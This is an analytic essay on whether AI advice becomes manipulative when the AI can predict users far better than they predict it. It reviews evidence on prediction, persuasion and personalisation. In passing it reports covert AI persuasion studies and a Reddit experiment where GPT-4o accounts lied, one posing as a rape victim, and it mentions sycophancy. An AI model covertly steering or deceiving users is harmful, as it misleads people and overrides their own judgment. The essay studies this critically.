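# Is a Large Gap in Capability Enough to Make Advice Manipulative?

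## The argument and the objection to it

People now ask AI systems for advice as well as facts, and an AI may come to understand its users far better than they understand it. Some people argue that advice across such a gap is manipulative even when every sentence is honest, because the AI can predict and steer what the user does. The usual reply, the ordinariness objection, is that unequal advice is an ordinary part of life. Parents, teachers, physicians and advertisers also understand people better than people understand them, and that alone does not make their advice manipulative. This objection combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

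Suppose a woman who has worked at an insurance company for eleven years asks an AI whether she should leave. She has told it about her savings, her manager, her poor sleep and a vague plan to retrain. The AI could give several honest answers, believing everything it said in each. If it begins with her savings and the state of the job market, she will stay. If it begins with what she wrote about her sleep, she will resign within the week. If it asks what would have to change for her to be content, she will put off the decision until spring. The AI can foresee with near certainty which answer leads to which decision. She can foresee nothing comparable about the AI, and she doesn't know how much her decision depends on the way the reply opens.

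Questions like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 26% concerned work and careers. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) had already suggested in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that people might turn to assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals, and warned that personalised, fluent systems would leave users open to inappropriate influence.

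The near-certain foresight is a stipulation that goes well beyond what researchers have measured in such conversations. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK each talked for 20 minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those assigned to discuss a personal problem said they had followed its advice, against 59.5% in a control group assigned to talk about hobbies. Among people who discussed careers, the figure was 64.8%. Giving the model personal details about the participants raised the rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%. By their own account, then, people readily act on an AI's recommendations, but the trial did not test whether a model could pick a decision in advance and bring it about. People also don't accept all the advice they get.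 *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. The philosophical question is what would follow if an AI did have the foresight in the example.

The argument for calling the advice manipulative is that if the AI knows which decision each answer will produce, it chooses the decision when it chooses an answer. The woman deliberates, and the decision feels to her like any other hard choice, but the AI could have given an answer that led her, after just as much deliberation, to decide differently. The AI's honesty doesn't answer this charge, because the answers that would have led to other decisions were honest too.

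The last step has some independent support. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that true statements can mislead, as when a politician says that some people may pay higher taxes under a plan that will raise everyone's. But that politician leaves listeners with a false picture of the plan, while the woman at the insurance company may end up with an accurate picture of her situation whichever answer she gets. In her case, the charge rests only on the foresight and the inequality that makes it possible, which are the target of the ordinariness objection.

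### Advice, persuasion, coercion and manipulation

To advise someone is to recommend what they should do and leave the decision to them. Advice can influence them in more than one way.

Rational persuasion works by giving reasons that the person can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on how to test AI models, characterizes it as persuasion that succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person thinks it through. Coercion works by force or threats that leave the target no reasonable alternative to doing what the coercer wants.

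Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think needs a justification. Philosophers disagree about the rest of the definition, but not all influence outside those two categories is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that someone who dresses up for an interview is trying to make an impression by non-rational means, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

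Whether the reply in the job case counts as manipulation depends partly on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The woman isn't fully aware of why the reply opens as it does, so this definition seems to cover the case if the AI chose that opening to get a particular decision out of her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* requires a deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy, which is harder to find in a reply that is honest throughout.

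"Capability asymmetry", or "the gap" for short, means a difference between an adviser and the person advised in knowledge, in ability to predict the other, or in power over the other's situation. People normally ask for advice because there is some gap of this sort. Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), a legal study of AI in medicine, argues that professional advice is valuable to clients because professionals know things that clients do not, and it treats this asymmetry as a central feature of the relationship. If knowing more were enough to make advice manipulative, every improvement in an adviser's competence would make the advice more suspect, and only advisers who knew no more than the people they advise could avoid manipulating them.

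That point applies better to knowledge of the subject than to prediction of the person. Patients do not choose a cardiologist for her skill at predicting what they will do. But the two are hard to separate in personal advice. Someone who asks whether to quit a job wants an adviser who can predict how she would cope with six months without a salary, and such an adviser can probably also predict something about how she will react to the advice.

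### The objection in six steps

Set out in full, the ordinariness objection has four premises and two conclusions.

(1) Parents, teachers, physicians and advertisers understand and predict people far better than people understand and predict them.

(2) Their advice is not manipulative on that account.

(3) So a gap does not by itself make advice manipulative.

(4) A far more capable AI differs from these advisers only in the size of the gap.

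(5) Enlarging something that is not a ground of wrongness does not make it one.

(6) So the size of the gap does not make the AI's advice manipulative.

The words "on that account" in (2) matter, because all four kinds of adviser do sometimes manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King's 1986 book on informed consent. A physician lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the physician, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, agrees to take it. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation because the physician applied pressure, and a physician who knew just as much but simply explained the case for the drug would not have manipulated anyone. Such examples are consistent with (2) as long as something other than the gap explains the manipulation.

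Advertisers are the least helpful example on the list. Critics such as the economist John Kenneth Galbraith have called advertising manipulative for decades, while the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom is. Anyone who thinks advertisers manipulate because they understand their audience too well will reject (2) for advertisers.

The objection does not need them. (3) denies that advice across a gap is always manipulative, so one counterexample is enough to establish it, provided the example contains the kind of gap the charge is about. A physician who knows more about kidneys than her patient can still advise him honestly, but the charge concerns foresight. A better example is a teacher who knows from long experience that a hesitant student will apply for a scholarship if she hears that her work is good enough, and will not apply otherwise. When the student asks, the teacher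 says that the work is good enough, because it is. The teacher foresaw the decision and her answer produced it, yet few people would call this manipulation. If they are right, (3) is established, whatever the truth about parents or advertisers.

Manipulation by the weaker party also favours (3). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children often resort to manipulative tactics because they have no other effective way to get what they want, and it quotes the nursing scholar Len Bowers, who interprets manipulation by prisoners as a low-key way of fighting back. So a manipulator need not be the more capable party overall. A child may know precisely when a tired parent will give in, which is a small predictive advantage, but it would be strange to say that the child's superior understanding is what makes a tantrum manipulative.

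Claim (6) does not follow from (3) alone, because (3) is only the claim that some advice across a gap is not manipulative. A critic can accept that and still hold that advice across a vastly larger gap is manipulative, just as someone can believe that a driver is fit to drive after one drink but not after ten. To get from the teacher to the AI, the objection also needs (4) to establish that the two cases differ only in the size of the gap, and (5) to establish that size makes no difference. More examples of honest teachers and doctors will not establish either premise, since they all involve gaps of the familiar size.

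Premise (4) is open to the same kind of attack that the objection makes on the charge. According to (4), the AI differs *only* in the size of the gap, so one other relevant difference would make it false. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, lists seven asymmetries between people and AI agents and says that three have no equivalent between humans. In one of these, a platform learns over time which tactics work on a particular user while presenting itself as a series of different characters, so the user never gets to know what is learning about them. But Rosenberg mostly has in mind virtual salespeople working for a sponsor, and a human sales team with a good shared customer file has part of the same advantage. His list does not settle whether (4) is false of an assistant answering a question about a job, but it does show that (4) is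 a substantial claim about AI systems that needs its own evidence.

A smaller problem is that premise (5) is about wrongness, while (6) is about manipulation, and advice can be wrong without being manipulative. For example, Anthropic classes an AI's agreeing that quitting your job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call" as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. That is a fault whether or not it is also manipulation. To make the argument valid, (5) has to be reworded as the claim that if something does not make advice manipulative, more of it never will either. Even if that claim is true, (6) leaves open whether an AI with an enormous advantage over its users wrongs them in some other way.

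### Two readings of "by itself"

The phrase "by itself" in (3) can mean that the gap is not sufficient for manipulation, so that some advice given across a gap is not manipulative. It can also mean that the gap is morally irrelevant, so that it never affects whether advice is manipulative, how serious the manipulation is, or what the adviser owes the other person. The example of the teacher and her student establishes only the first claim, which is much weaker.

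There is good reason to doubt the claim that the gap is irrelevant. In the example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, the patient gives way partly because the person who will be upset is a physician. The same displeasure from a stranger in the waiting room would hardly have moved the patient. The physician's authority was not enough to make the advice manipulative, since another physician with equal authority could have advised the patient properly, but it helps explain why the pressure worked. Professional law treats the gap similarly. Haupt describes a framework of licensing, informed consent, malpractice liability and fiduciary duties (duties to act in the client's interest) that governs advice from people who know more than their clients. None of these rules makes superior knowledge an offence, but much of the framework would be hard to explain if the inequality had no moral bearing on what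 advisers may do.

Tarsney's argument about AI also raises doubts about the same point. He notes that people tolerate a good deal of mild deception and manipulation from one another, such as a lawyer professing confidence she does not feel, or a car maker mentioning its own safety award but omitting a competitor's better one. He argues that they can safely do this partly because they expect such behaviour and can adjust for it, and partly because a "rough parity" of intellectual and communicative abilities limits how far anyone can exploit it. He concludes that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people apply to each other. This does not imply that a large gap is sufficient for manipulation, so Tarsney can accept (3) on its weaker reading. But if he is right about parity, some of the tolerance that human advisers and advertisers enjoy depends on the gap being modest,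 and a verdict about them does not automatically apply to an adviser whose abilities far exceed those of the people it advises.

This matters most for (5). If the gap were morally irrelevant, (5) would be easy to accept in this case, because increasing an irrelevant factor changes nothing. But if the gap is merely insufficient, (5) does not follow, because as the gap grows, fewer or weaker additional factors may be enough to make advice manipulative. With a small gap, a recommendation might be manipulative only if the adviser threatens or lies, while with a very large one, a slight preference about what the woman at the insurance company decides might be enough. The gap may not work this way, but someone who defends (3) with the example of the teacher has not yet given a reason to think it doesn't, and needs one before moving on to (6).

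## Three kinds of gap and how large they are

Someone can understand a person well in one respect and poorly in another. A cardiologist may know all about her patient's heart but not whether he will take his tablets, while his wife, who knows little about hearts, knows that he won't. Premise (1) of the ordinariness objection, that familiar advisers understand and predict people far better than the reverse, assumes that understanding is a single thing that some people have more of.

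The gap between an adviser and the person advised can take three forms. In a knowledge gap, the adviser knows more about the subject of the advice, as the cardiologist does. In a prediction gap, the adviser can predict the other person's responses better than that person can predict the adviser's. In a power gap, the adviser controls the other person's options, rewards or surroundings. The charge against AI advice is based on the prediction gap, so (1) supports the objection only if familiar advisers also have one.

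A prediction gap depends on how well each person predicts the other. If a father and his teenage daughter predict each other equally well, there is no gap between them, however accurate they are. Studies of human advisers usually measure only how well the adviser predicts the other person. They can still put an upper limit on the gap, because an adviser who does no better than guessing cannot be much better at predicting than the other person.

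The gap between physicians and patients is mainly one of knowledge. Physicians also have some power because they control prescriptions and referrals, and they have more over hospitalized patients. But most patients can refuse a treatment or see another doctor. Parents of young children have all three gaps. They know more about the world, have watched the child react to things since birth, and decide what it eats and when it goes to bed.

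Teachers know their subject and have some power through marks and references. Their predictions are largely about types of pupil. The teacher in the scholarship example knew how hesitant students react to encouragement, which she could have learned without knowing this student well. Advertisers may know more than buyers about the product, but their prediction gap is small. An advertiser can profit from a campaign that changes one purchase in a thousand, so it needs only a rough idea of how an audience will respond and doesn't have to predict what any particular person will do.

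### Rosenberg's list

Rosenberg lists seven asymmetries between people and AI agents that talk to them through augmented-reality glasses. All but one fall under the same headings.

Four of the seven concern prediction. Under "familiarity", the agent has a file on the user's age, interests and politics, while the user knows nothing about the agent, whose apparent age and personality are invented. Under "emotional", the agent reads the user's face and voice, but the user can learn nothing from the agent's fabricated expressions. "Continuity" is the case already mentioned, in which the platform appears as a series of different characters. "Strategic" covers training in sales, negotiation and human psychology.

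Two more are mostly knowledge gaps. Under "information", the agent can pick from a nearly unlimited stock of facts that the user has no time to check. Under "intelligence", it can out-reason and out-plan the user. "Authority" is the exception because it is about the user, specifically people's readiness to defer to something they believe is smarter than they are. That readiness would strengthen any of the agent's other advantages.

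None of the seven is a power gap. Elsewhere in the chapter, however, Rosenberg imagines glasses that hide a homeless encampment behind a simulated construction fence, which would give whoever ran them control over part of the wearer's surroundings.

The familiarity and emotional items also suggest that an AI does not have to read people exceptionally well to have a prediction gap over them. If it read customers about as well as a decent salesperson does, but they could not read it at all, its gap would still be wider than the salesperson's. But much of the list is a forecast about what companies will build, and Rosenberg does not measure how well any existing system predicts a person.

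### How well people predict each other

Some of the best evidence about human advisers comes from medicine. When a patient cannot make decisions and has left no instructions, most US states direct clinicians to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well relatives do this, researchers ask patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and then ask the relatives to predict the answers.

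*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted about 68% of the time. Over 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life, which a patient either wants or doesn't, so a coin toss would have been right about half the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

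Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not help in those studies either, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites more recent research with similar results. In one exception, a 1994 study included in the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. The median rate of agreement in that review was 71%.

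Even these figures can overstate how well relatives predict patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, surrogates matched the patients' choices 76.5% of the time. They did best, at 96%, when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been right more often than the surrogates were. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Across the four stroke scenarios, kappa ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.18.

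Adult children may do worse, even though they have known their parents all their lives. Hahne and Carpenter (2022), in *Family Decision-Making in Serious Illness Scenarios*, asked 68 adult children to predict what their parents would want in four serious illnesses. The children were right 42.3% of the time, and their estimates of their own accuracy were almost unrelated to their actual accuracy. The study was small, and its percentage isn't directly comparable with the others because the tasks differed.

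Physicians' predictions do not support premise (1) either. Shalowitz and colleagues note several studies in which physicians predicted patients' treatment choices less accurately than relatives did. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* compared whether 518 patients wanted to hear their one-year risk of death with what their physicians thought they wanted. The physicians were right in 55% of cases, with a kappa of 0.066. About 69% of the patients wanted to know, so the physicians would have been right more often if they had assumed that every patient did.

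The mistakes can also be mostly in one direction. *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* found that in Taiwan nearly 90% of patients would favour supportive care at the end of life, but only 15.8% of physicians believed their patients would.

All of this concerns what people want, and an adviser who can't guess that might still know how people react to what they hear. A surgeon may have noticed that patients usually agree to an operation when she starts with the survival rate. But that is knowledge about patients in general, and Shalowitz and colleagues show how well general knowledge can predict what patients want. They used surveys of the American public to devise a crude rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare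 the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

So a rule that took no account of the individual did as well as people who had often lived with the patient for decades. Teachers and physicians may make many of their everyday predictions the same way. An experienced teacher has seen many hesitant students, and if most of them behave alike, she will seem to understand each one individually.

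End-of-life choices are a hard test of how well people predict a relative's wishes, because people rarely face these choices and families often avoid the subject. A wife who couldn't predict whether her husband would want a ventilator can probably predict what he will order for lunch. A mother who has put the same four-year-old to bed a thousand times gets feedback on her predictions every night, and these studies are not evidence against the common belief that she predicts the child's behavior well.

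### How well firms and language models predict individuals

Advertisers have far more data about their audience than any teacher, but the evidence suggests they can't do much with it, at least in politics. Qubit's *A fizetett politikai hirdetésekkel nem lehet hatékonyan szavazótábort bővíteni* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers removed political advertisements from some users' feeds and left them in place for the rest. Removing the advertisements had no measurable effect on what users knew, how polarised they were, whether they took part in politics or what they thought of the candidates.

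Most of those advertisements targeted the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for donations. That takes some ability to sort people into groups, but much less than predicting what a particular voter will do and knowing what to say to change it. Presidential elections are also unusual because most voters already have firm views, so advertising may work better for shoe companies than for candidates.

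Language models might do what advertisers cannot, because they can take in everything a person has written or answered and respond to it directly. Researchers have tested this with "digital twins", which are models given a file about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an encouraging early result from Park and colleagues, who built twins from long interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire about Americans' attitudes. The twins scored 0.83, where 1 means they matched people's answers as well as the people matched their own when asked again. Adding survey answers raised the score to 0.86. But twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74. In economic games, the score was 0.66.

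The largest independent test found much less. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 preregistered studies, whose main measures they fixed in advance. They gave each twin a person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking, money and other topics. They then asked both the person and the twin new questions, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job, and measured 164 outcomes across the studies.

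They scored accuracy by the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's on the answer scale, with 1 for a perfect match. Random answers score 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, a model with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the full twin scored 0.748. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, so adding hundreds of the person's other answers to facts such as age, income, religion and politics hardly improved the model's accuracy.

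The twins did slightly better on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. It averaged about 0.20 for full twins and 0.145 for demographic ones, so the extra data did help to tell people apart. But 0.20 is still a weak correlation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the one between height and intelligence.

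Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's social media posts instead of questionnaires and asked the models to fill in a personality test as that person would. Neither having the posts nor having more of them consistently improved the predictions. The models did better with people near the average than with people at the extremes, as would happen if they were largely describing a typical person. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both far behind the best models of late 2026. More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that the difficulty lies more in working out which of a person's earlier answers matter for a new question than in the amount of data.

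Better models may close some of this distance, and predicting questionnaire answers, as the twins did, differs from predicting how someone will react halfway through a conversation. Still, the AI in the job example can foresee with near certainty which of three openings will make one woman resign, while the published twins' predictions were hardly better than those based on a person's age, income and politics alone.

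### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

A system could be bad at predicting people and still be very good at changing their minds. The most thorough comparison with human experts is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

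In the first experiment, people in the UK rated how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with someone or something trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change with what happened after a chat about a neutral topic. They made considerable efforts to find good human opponents:

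- 132 ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points.
- 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved people by 7.2 points.
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points. They had chosen the policies themselves and had spent about eight paid hours researching them.

The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the other two groups by more. A later experiment tested 19 canvassers who raise money and support for a living, each of whom had held about 10,000 such conversations. The AI beat them by 5.9 points.

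In the donation experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus they had earned by taking part. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about larger gifts, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the stakes as low.

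The remaining experiment matters most for premise (1), because it helps explain why the AI won. The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could have been due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

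The researchers also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. In the first attempt, the debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

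That is hard to explain if the AI had been winning because it was better at reading people. The slowed-down AI's conversations had as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, so it had about as much information about each person. If it had worked out which argument would persuade someone, it could have made that argument in fifty words.

The amount of information did change. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive a group was. When the AI was restricted, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense that it understood them fell by only about 7.

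Hackenburg and colleagues do not claim to know why more claims persuade more, but one possibility they mention is that a person who hears many arguments is more likely to hear one they are receptive to. If that is right, a persuader who can make 37 points does not need to predict which will work. Whether or not it is right, the advantage looks more like a knowledge gap combined with the ability to write very quickly than like a prediction gap. It also resembles Rosenberg's information asymmetry, including his worry about facts that arrive faster than anyone can check them. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false, and the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other party had made things up.

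The experiment does not rule out that the AI persuaded partly by reading the person it was talking to. The researchers cut the speed and length of its replies together, and an AI with fewer words has less room to use what it has noticed about someone. More importantly, they told the AI to persuade by giving information. An AI told to study the person first and tailor its words to them might have won in a different way or done worse.

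### Personalisation and advice

Other studies have tested that more directly by giving models information about the people they talk to, and this has made little difference to how persuasive the models are. In three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, Rand and Summerfield and their co-authors found that training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. They concluded that personalisation and model size were less likely sources of persuasive power than training and instructions.

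Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, interprets this research the same way. Models that gave more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect. Simon also reports that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes an experiment in which neither conversation nor heavy customisation beat one basic argument. The studies therefore disagree about whether conversation helps, but they agree that customisation has little or no benefit.

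Politics may be a poor guide to advice about someone's own life, where personal details are relevant. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is closer to the job example. In that trial, personal information did make people slightly more likely to report following the AI's advice, and it was the only one of the three features the researchers varied that reliably did so. This effect could arise without foresight, because advice that takes account of someone's circumstances is usually better, and people have more reason to follow it.

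The more striking result in that trial is how many people said they had followed the advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said so, and whether the advice was consequential or trivial made no clear difference. Many people in the control group said the same, so the conversations about personal problems don't fully explain this. Still, an adviser whose recommendations most people follow has considerable influence, even without any special ability to predict what people will do. Like a trusted doctor, it can expect that advising someone to leave their job will make them more likely to leave.

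### Do the effects appear outside the laboratory?

Researchers disagree about how much of this persuasive power exists outside experiments in which people are paid for their attention, but the laboratory results are fairly consistent. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved some opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters in the US by almost four.

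Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nothing similar has happened in real politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that and did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of those contacted replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five operations, none of which had gained a real audience.

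Some of this evidence is weak. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an advertisement made with AI involves no conversation. The reply rate is more informative, but it measures only whether people engaged with the chatbot, not how it affected them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) also describes the texting as mostly a way to hear from more voters and only sometimes a way to persuade them.

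A field experiment gives a better test. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a question with two possible answers, the eight weeks of covert argument moved people by about one percentage point, and the single open conversation moved them by 21.

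This is the persuasion experiment most relevant to the charge against AI advice, because the chatbot spent two months trying to steer people without telling them. It had little success. A shift of one point might still matter across millions of voters, but it is far from making an individual's decision for her. The result is limited, though, because the chatbot argued only when the policy came up naturally, which may not have been often, and because people may hold political views more firmly than a vague plan to retrain.

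The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts outperformed about 98% of human users, compared with about 78% in OpenAI's own test on similar material. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment a more realistic guide to malicious uses, though he estimates overall that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion.

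Attention explains much of the disagreement. Simon thinks getting people's attention is the hard part of persuasion, and cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The users of that Reddit forum and the people in the laboratory had already given their attention, as has someone who asks an AI whether to quit her job. So the difficulty of getting attention, which most limits AI in politics, does little to protect people who seek advice.

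Persuasive effects also fade, and this limit does apply to advice. In the *Vanguard* report, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the US. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their policy experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had become too small to detect. But resigning is harder to undo than a change of opinion, so an effect that lasts a week may be enough to decide whether someone quits a job.

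### How far premise (1) holds

The table gives a judgement for each role. The entries on physicians, advertisers and AI draw on the studies above, while those on parents and teachers rest more on everyday experience.

| Adviser | Knowledge gap | Prediction gap | Power gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Large | Small where a patient's own wishes are concerned | Moderate, larger in hospital |
| Parent of a young child | Large | Probably large | Large |
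| Teacher | Large in the subject taught | Moderate, mostly from experience of similar pupils | Moderate |
| Advertiser | Some, about the product | Weak, and about groups | Usually small |
| Current AI model | Large on many subjects | Uncertain: it predicts individuals poorly, but they may see little of it in return | Small, unless it controls the user's surroundings |

If (1) is a claim about knowledge, it is obviously true of physicians and teachers. But the objection needs a claim about prediction, and that is probably true of parents with young children, partly true of teachers, and mostly false of physicians and advertisers. A physician whose guesses about what her patient wants to hear are little better than chance does not predict him "far better" than he predicts her, since he may well have guessed before the appointment that she would tell him to stop smoking.

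Intermediate conclusion (3) still holds, because the scholarship teacher is still a counterexample. But the objection is weaker, because it no longer seems that people live with large prediction gaps all the time and have learned to accept them. The one familiar adviser who probably has a large gap is the parent of a small child. Parents are entitled to make many decisions for the child, and nobody thinks an AI may do that for a woman who has worked at an insurance company for eleven years.

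The evidence for the other side is no stronger. The models that beat champion debaters seem to have won mainly by saying more, and attempts to make models predict particular people have mostly produced slightly better guesses about people like them. An AI that could determine the woman's decision by choosing its opening sentence would be far more capable than any physician or advertiser, and than any model in these experiments.

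## What makes influence manipulative

According to both premises (2) and (3) of the ordinariness objection, understanding people better is not enough to make an adviser manipulative. Whether the premises are true depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have several competing theories of it. The premises are safest if they hold on all of these theories.

Two cases make the theories easier to compare. A physician believes that a frightened patient should have a heart operation that 90% of patients survive. In the first case, she tells him that out of a hundred people like him ninety survive and ten die, explains what the operation would do for him, and asks what worries him. In the second case, she tells him only that the operation has a 90% survival rate, because she knows this will win his consent. She has noticed in her own practice that patients are more likely to choose an operation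 if they hear its survival rate than if they hear its fatality rate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence of the same effect.

In both cases she tells the truth and has the same medical knowledge, authority and ability to predict the patient. If she manipulates him in the second case but not in the first, the gap in capability cannot explain the difference.

Some philosophers would defend her even in the second case. They argue that a physician has to mention one figure first, so her wording will influence the patient whatever she does, and choosing it deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that a man on a packed train will inevitably bump into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him miss his interview. Similarly, an influence that would be harmless as an accident,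 such as the physician's wording, may be objectionable when someone picks it for its effect.

### Bypassing reason

Many people think of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. That is too strict a test for manipulation, because it excludes guilt trips and emotional blackmail, whose victims do deliberate. By the same test, the physician manipulates the patient in neither case, since the patient hears a fact, thinks about it and decides.

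On a looser reading, manipulation brings non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. This reading separates the two cases. A 90% chance of surviving is the same fact as a 10% chance of dying, so if the patient would agree after hearing one and refuse after hearing the other, his decision depends on the wording, which is not a reason for or against the operation. In the first case he hears both figures, so the wording influences him less. But the looser reading covers too much. It would count graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking as manipulative because they work partly through fear or disgust, and they are not obviously manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new.

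Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. He argues that manipulators exploit people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The physician in the second case fits this description even if the operation is the patient's best option, because she intends her wording to determine a choice that should depend on the facts.

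Sound reasoning doesn't rule out manipulation, however. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss an example from Moti Gorin in which a politician discovers that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, although she doesn't care about the environment at all. The voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion, yet she seems to be manipulating them. If she is, what makes her influence manipulative must have something to do with her attitude to what she says.

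### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer intends to lead someone astray. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions all have norms or ideals, and that manipulation is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Lies, red herrings, temptation and sulking can all be manipulation because each can be an attempt to move someone away from one of these ideals.

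Whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideals the influencer accepts for the other person. Noggle compares this with lying, since people who assert something they believe to be false are lying even if it turns out to be true. He adds that under any other standard, people could manipulate others without knowing it, and there is little point in forbidding something people cannot tell they are doing.

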